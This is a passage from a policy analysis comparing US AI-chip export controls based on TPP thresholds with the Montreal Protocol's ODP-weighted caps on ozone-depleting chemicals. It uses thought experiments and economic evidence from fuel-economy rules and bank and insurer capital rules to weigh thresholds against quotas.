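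Measured benchmarks would capture the combined effect of bandwidth, capacity, reliability and software. A regulator could run a standard model on each chip and count the tokens it generates. But *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel et al., 2025) reports on six months of comparing the two companies' chips, and the team did not get the simple answer they expected because the results differed from task to task. A regulator would have to choose the tasks, and every choice would favor some company.

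Benchmark results would also change over time. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) point out in *InferenceMAX* that software for running models improves every day. A fivefold gain in two months could take a chip that passed the test at a third of the limit well above it before the shipment reached the customer. A manufacturer could also submit a chip with poor software and let buyers write better software. And a company can't benchmark a chip that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a design before learning whether it could export the chip.

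Another option is to score chips by performance per dollar. The Institute for Progress argues that performance per chip has limited strategic importance, because a customer can link more of the cheaper chips. It estimates that the H200 offers 70 percent of the B300's training performance per dollar at 8 bits, though its TPP is 28 percent of the B300's. Performance per dollar is useful for analysts but would make a poor legal test, because the seller sets the price and large customers negotiate privately. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the chips out of their price analysis because they could not find reliable figures.

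BIS could instead give each chip separate scores for training and inference. The training score might combine TPP with interconnect bandwidth, and the inference score might combine memory bandwidth with capacity. Officials could then allow one kind of work and restrict the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes hardware that would physically enforce such a distinction. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. That connection is fast enough for text but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange during training, so the group can run a finished model but can't efficiently join a large training run.

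Limiting the speed of connections between chips would require inspectors at the data center, because the speed depends on how the buyer installs the chips, and a score at the point of sale can't guarantee that. Better methods for training across slow connections would also make the limit less effective. Separate scores for training and inference made more sense when training created a model's abilities and inference only used them. A developer who relies on reinforcement learning now spends much of a training run generating text, which is inference, so a license for "inference only" chips could supply a large part of what the developer needs to build a stronger model.

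## What would happen if each regime used the other's method

The Montreal Protocol caps a weighted total, while 3A090 applies thresholds to individual products. ODP also measures ozone loss more closely than TPP measures useful computing power. When a chip escapes control without becoming much less dangerous, the cause could be either the threshold or the metric. Nvidia's RTX 4090D had a fairly accurate TPP score and escaped because the rule was a threshold. Halon-1211 was capped, but its weight was less than half of what it should have been.

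Swapping the two forms while keeping each metric helps separate these causes. No regulator has tried either swap, so both cases below are thought experiments. Their results are inferred from legal values and published chip specifications.

### Thought experiment: a threshold for ozone chemicals

A threshold rule for ozone in 1987 might have banned every chemical with an ODP of 0.2 or more and left all others alone. The 0.2 cutoff comes from the ozone rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990. Those rules, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2021), require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to put every substance with an ODP of 0.2 or more in "class I," the stricter of two classes.

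The imaginary ban would cover all the CFCs and halons in the original treaty, and producers would move to HCFCs. If they replaced 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 with 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b, which has a legal ODP of 0.1, the damage would fall by 90 percent. But nothing would limit the tonnage of HCFCs. If output of HCFC-141b grew by 5 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after about 47 years, and the damage would return to its original level.

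Producers would also have no reason to choose the least harmful of the unrestricted chemicals. HCFC-123 has a legal ODP of 0.02, about a fifth of HCFC-141b's, yet the ban would leave both unrestricted. Under a weighted cap, a company could make five tonnes of HCFC-123 for every tonne of HCFC-141b it gave up.

Getting just below the line would be difficult with a pure chemical. Congress assigned ODPs to 25 substances, and none of the values lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Blends could fill that gap. A mixture of 30 percent CFC-115 (ODP 0.6) and 70 percent HCFC-123 has an average ODP of

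0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.194.

If the threshold applied to finished products, a supplier could sell any amount of this mixture, even though the CFC would cause 93 percent of the damage. A ban on making the CFC itself would prevent this.

One advantage of the threshold over a cap is that it tolerates large errors in the metric. The treaty's ODP for halon-1211 is much too low but still far above the 0.2 threshold. The error matters only when someone uses the number to decide how much of one chemical can replace another.

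#### How US law treated chemicals below the line

Congress mainly used the ODP threshold of 0.2 to decide how soon production of a chemical had to end. The law ended production of class I substances in 2000, or 2002 for methyl chloroform, with some exceptions. Class II has no minimum ODP, and the EPA must add to it any substance that it knows or can reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer.

For class II, the law froze each company's production at its baseline level from 2015 and bans production from 2030. Since 2015 it has also prohibited most uses of newly made class II substances, though companies may still use them to service refrigeration equipment built before 2020. The EPA later accelerated the US phaseout. Its *Ozone Layer Protection Glossary* explains that the HCFCs with the highest ODPs had to be phased out first.

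Methyl chloroform has a legal ODP of only 0.1, but Congress listed it as a class I substance and barred the EPA from removing it from that class. The law gives no reason, but it was probably because industry used so much of the chemical. In 1987, delegates had put its weighted contribution at 6.7 percent.

Congress also anticipated that many weak chemicals could together become a problem. It told NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to report on atmospheric chlorine at least every three years. If class II substances were likely to raise chlorine more than 0.5 parts per billion above the official projection, the EPA had to inform Congress immediately.

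The U.S. Code (2013) also lets companies exchange production allowances for different chemicals in proportion to their ODPs, but only within the same group. US law therefore used ODP both to sort chemicals into two classes and to set the exchange rate for allowances, and it limited quantities in both classes.

### Thought experiment: a TPP quota for chips

Suppose BIS gives a buyer a quota of 12 million TPP and counts every chip toward it, however weak. The real 12 million TPP figure is a license threshold for data centers, and it doesn't count chips outside 3A090. Under the quota, the buyer could have almost 758 H100s or about 5,070 H20s. The table gives whole chips and uses speeds and bandwidths from Nvidia and the Institute for Progress.

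| Chip | Chips within the quota | Combined 8-bit speed (quadrillion operations per second) | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 1,498 | 2,536 |
| H200 | 757 | 1,498 | 3,634 |
| H20 | 5,067 | 1,500 | 20,268 |
| B300 | 214 | 963 | 1,712 |

The H20s provide the same arithmetic as the H100s and eight times the memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model generates text. The B300 is the worst choice for a buyer who works with 8-bit numbers, because its TPP comes from its fast 4-bit mode. That buyer would get 56 percent more arithmetic from H100s, an older chip.

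#### What the extra bandwidth costs

A buyer who chose H20s would need 6.7 times as many chips as one who chose H100s. At the Institute for Progress's price of about $11,500 each, the H20s would cost $58 million. Assuming an H100 costs $30,000, the 757 H100s would cost about $23 million. Nvidia rates the H20 at up to 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700, so the H20s would draw about 2.0 megawatts in total and the H100s about 0.5.

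Networking costs rise too. The Institute for Progress assumes that they grow in proportion to the number of chips, with a further jump whenever a cluster needs another layer of switches. In its reference cluster, servers account for 71 percent of the cost, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent. If an H100 cluster has the same split, the H20 cluster costs roughly

0.71 × 2.6 + 0.19 × 6.7 + 0.10 × 3.8 ≈ 3.5

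times as much. This is a rough estimate, partly because the reference cluster uses B300s.

Few buyers would want the H20s for training, because they would pay three and a half times as much for the same arithmetic. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, the H20s would still offer about 2.3 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Buyers doing that work might prefer H20s even without a quota, but the quota would strengthen the preference. The extra costs therefore limit the strategy much more for training than for running models.

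#### How designers would respond

The quota would end the practice of designing chips to fall just below a threshold, as the H20 does by 1 percent. A buyer could have 5,002 chips with a TPP of 2,399 or 4,997 with a TPP of 2,401, and a difference of five chips would not justify a redesign.

Designers would instead have an incentive to maximize whatever TPP leaves out. A chip with half the H20's TPP and the same memory would double the bandwidth available under the quota, to about 40,500 TB/s. The buyer would again need twice as many chips, and at some point the cost would outweigh the gain.

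BIS could limit this by adding a second cap, on total bandwidth. If that cap were 2,536 TB/s, the bandwidth of the 757 H100s, the buyer could have at most 634 H20s. The Montreal Protocol's separate groups serve a similar purpose, though each chemical counts toward only one group and each chip would count toward both caps. Daniel, Solomon and colleagues (2012), in *Limitations of single-basket trading*, compared these groups with the Kyoto Protocol's single basket for greenhouse gases. They found that a single basket for ozone chemicals could have put the Montreal Protocol's early success at risk, because the same weighted total can have different environmental effects. Using climate policy as an example, they also found that the uncertainty about these effects was smaller when emissions fell quickly. A chip quota that stayed at 12 million TPP, or rose with the industry, would not have that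 advantage.

### Bunching below a line and distorted choices under a weight

A threshold like 3A090's is what economists call a notch. Kleven's review of this research, *Bunching* (2016), distinguishes notches from kinks. An income tax that charges a higher rate only on earnings above $50,000 has a kink at that point. If earning one more dollar also raised the tax on the first $50,000, the tax would have a notch, and many people would try to earn $49,999. Economists call the resulting cluster just below the threshold bunching.

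A chipmaker facing a notch sells a reduced chip when

profit from the reduced chip > expected profit from the full chip under the controls.

If the full chip is only slightly above the threshold, getting below it takes only a small cut in performance and is nearly always worthwhile. If a license would almost certainly be refused, the expected return from trying to sell the full chip is close to zero, so even a severe cut can be worthwhile. Nvidia cut the H100's TPP by 85 percent to make the H20.

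Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured bunching among Japanese cars. Japan set fuel-economy targets that dropped in steps as a car's weight increased, so a manufacturer could get an easier target by making a car slightly heavier. Ito and Sallee compared the actual distribution of weights with the smooth one expected without the steps, and estimated that manufacturers made 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them, and by a rough calculation the added danger cost about $1 billion a year.

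Die area plays a similar role in the chip rules to vehicle weight in Japan's fuel-economy rules, since the H20 needs its large die to stay under a performance density threshold. Extra steel worked against Japan's aim of saving fuel, but extra silicon makes computing power more expensive for the buyer, which is partly what BIS wants.

A weighted cap has no such step. Let w be an item's weight and λ the value to the buyer of one more unit of quota. Each item then uses up quota worth

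λ × w.

If an item's true contribution to harm is s, measured in the same units as its weight w, the right charge is λ × s. When w is below s, the quota charges too little for the item and buyers will choose too much of it. For work limited by memory bandwidth, a fair weight for the H20 would be about 18,900, more than the H100's 15,832. The H20's TPP is 2,368, so the quota would charge about an eighth of the right amount.

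#### Evidence from banks and insurers

Capital rules for insurers show what happens when weights are coarse. Regulators require an insurer to hold capital, a cushion against losses, in proportion to the weighted total of its bonds. Until 2021, the rules for US life insurers used six weights, and a bond rated AAA, the top rating, carried the same 0.39 percent charge as a riskier one rated A−. Becker and Ivashina (2013), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, found that among bonds with the same rating, insurers tended to hold those with higher yields and more risk. This tendency was stronger among insurers more constrained by the capital requirement.

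In 2021, regulators replaced the six weights with twenty. The charge fell to 0.16 percent for AAA bonds and rose to 1.02 percent for A− bonds. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers most affected then bought more bonds with private ratings, which agencies do not publish. For bonds from the same company at the same time, private ratings led to charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than public ratings. Privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, which suggests they were riskier. Correcting for the inflated ratings removed about half of the apparent improvement in insurers' portfolios.

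More precise weights made a favorable measurement more valuable. A chemical company cannot look for an assessor who will give it a better ODP, because the treaty sets one value for each substance that applies to everyone. TPP is calculated with a fixed formula, so a lenient assessor could do little to change it. If BIS replaced TPP with measured performance on a set of tasks, the choice of laboratory would matter much more.

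Banks faced a similar problem after the Basel I agreement of 1988 set international rules for their capital. Loans to companies generally had the same weight whether the borrower was strong or weak. In a review for the Basel Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues asked whether banks had weakened the rules by moving to riskier assets within the same band.

Basel I also contained a notch at one year. When a bank promised to lend to a company on demand, half of the unused amount counted toward the bank's weighted total if the promise ran for more than a year, and none of it counted otherwise. *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) shows that 364-day credit lines, rare before the agreement, soon became common. Fees on short credit lines fell relative to those on longer ones. The 2004 Basel II agreement counted at least 20 percent of the unused amount for most short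 credit lines, and 364-day lines lost their popularity.

Plosser and Santos estimate that banks would pay at least five cents to reduce their required capital by a dollar, which is a rough value for λ in banking. The 364-day credit line also shows that a weighted total does not prevent bunching if some items have zero weight. The AI Diffusion Rule's national quotas would have had the same weakness, since they did not count any chip outside 3A090.

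### Fixed molecules and chips made to order

A chemical company cannot change the ODP of CFC-11, but it can switch to a molecule with a lower ODP, much as Nvidia can choose almost any TPP for its next chip. ODP may therefore be easier to game than its fixed values suggest. The chemical industry did switch molecules. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen produces HCFC-22, whose legal ODP is 0.05 instead of 1.0.

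Fixed properties are not enough on their own, but switching molecules usually lowers the ozone depletion score by reducing the harm, as the switch to HCFC-22 did. The A800, by contrast, escaped export controls while remaining nearly as good as the A100 for training.

Nvidia could get a gaming card below 4,800 TPP by switching off 11 percent of its cores, but a chemist cannot make a version of CFC-12 with 11 percent less ODP. Changing even one atom also changes properties such as the boiling point. HCFC-22 differs from CFC-12 by one atom, but it boils at about −41°C and CFC-12 at about −30°C, so a refrigerator designed for one will not work properly with the other. A reduced chip usually runs the same software as the original. Exploiting an error in a chemical's weight is therefore slower and more expensive than exploiting an error in a chip's.

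The objection is stronger for effects that ODP does not capture. EIA (2024), a briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, attributes the rapid growth of HFCs directly to the Montreal Protocol. The group cites a projection that the 2016 controls on HFCs will prevent emissions equivalent to about 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. The switch to HFCs shows how readily an industry finds molecules that score well on the one property a regulator measures, even when it is not gaming the metric.

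In principle, a company could also look for a molecule whose ODP understates the damage it does to ozone, such as a very short-lived gas for use near the tropics. No company appears to have developed a gas for this reason. A new gas could also escape control until regulators listed it. To shorten that delay, US law requires the EPA to add qualifying substances at least every three years. Anyone can petition for an addition, and the EPA must respond within 180 days.

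The strength of the fixed-molecule argument also depends on the form of the rule. Under a weighted cap, a blend counts as the sum of its ingredients, so a company gains nothing by mixing them. Under a threshold for finished products, a company could mix fixed molecules to reach almost any score, which would make chemical products nearly as adjustable as chips.

### When a threshold is the better tool

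A threshold makes most sense when one strong item can do something that many weak ones cannot. If seven linked H20s could never come close to an H100, BIS could ignore the number of H20s and concentrate on blocking H100 exports. But buyers can link chips well enough for most work, so this condition holds only partly. It probably held more fully for supercomputers before researchers learned to build clusters from ordinary machines.

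Thresholds are also useful when the regulator cannot observe the total. The Montreal Protocol's members report their own production and trade, but China does not report its stock of AI chips to BIS. BIS can count licensed exports, but not smuggled chips or everything Huawei makes. It could cap American exports, but it would not know China's total computing power. To apply a threshold, an exporter only needs to know the specifications of the chip it wants to sell.

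Rough metrics suit thresholds better than caps, provided that the items fall into clearly separate groups. A regulator who is unsure whether an H100 is worth four H20s or seven can still restrict only the H100, but would have to choose a ratio to run a cap covering both. The gap between ODPs of 0.1 and 0.6 would make a threshold fairly safe for chemicals. A similar gap between chips would not last, because manufacturers would design chips to fill it if they gained from doing so.

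Thresholds also reduce administrative work. Ito and Sallee cite research showing that exempting small firms can be the best policy when each additional firm adds administrative costs. The same reasoning applies to small chips, which no government would want to count individually. A phone whose AI processor performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 280, so it would take about 43,000 such phones to use up a quota of 12 million TPP.

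Any practical quota would therefore need a minimum score below which chips didn't count, and designers could design chips to score just under it. With a minimum of 2,400, a buyer could match an H100's TPP with seven uncounted chips, but with a minimum of 300 it would need 53, and the cost of linking them would discourage most buyers. A low minimum could therefore exempt phones without making the quota easy to evade.

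In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes a similar combination for training runs. A regulator would identify high-stakes runs using a computing threshold and other signs of a model's abilities. It would then cap the total computing power available for those runs and let developers trade permits. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold.

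The proposal also adjusts permit requirements for risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better results would need fewer permits. If a good evaluation halved the requirement, a developer could do twice as much training with the same permits. Developers would have the same reason as insurers to look for a lenient evaluator, so the regulator would probably need to choose the evaluators.
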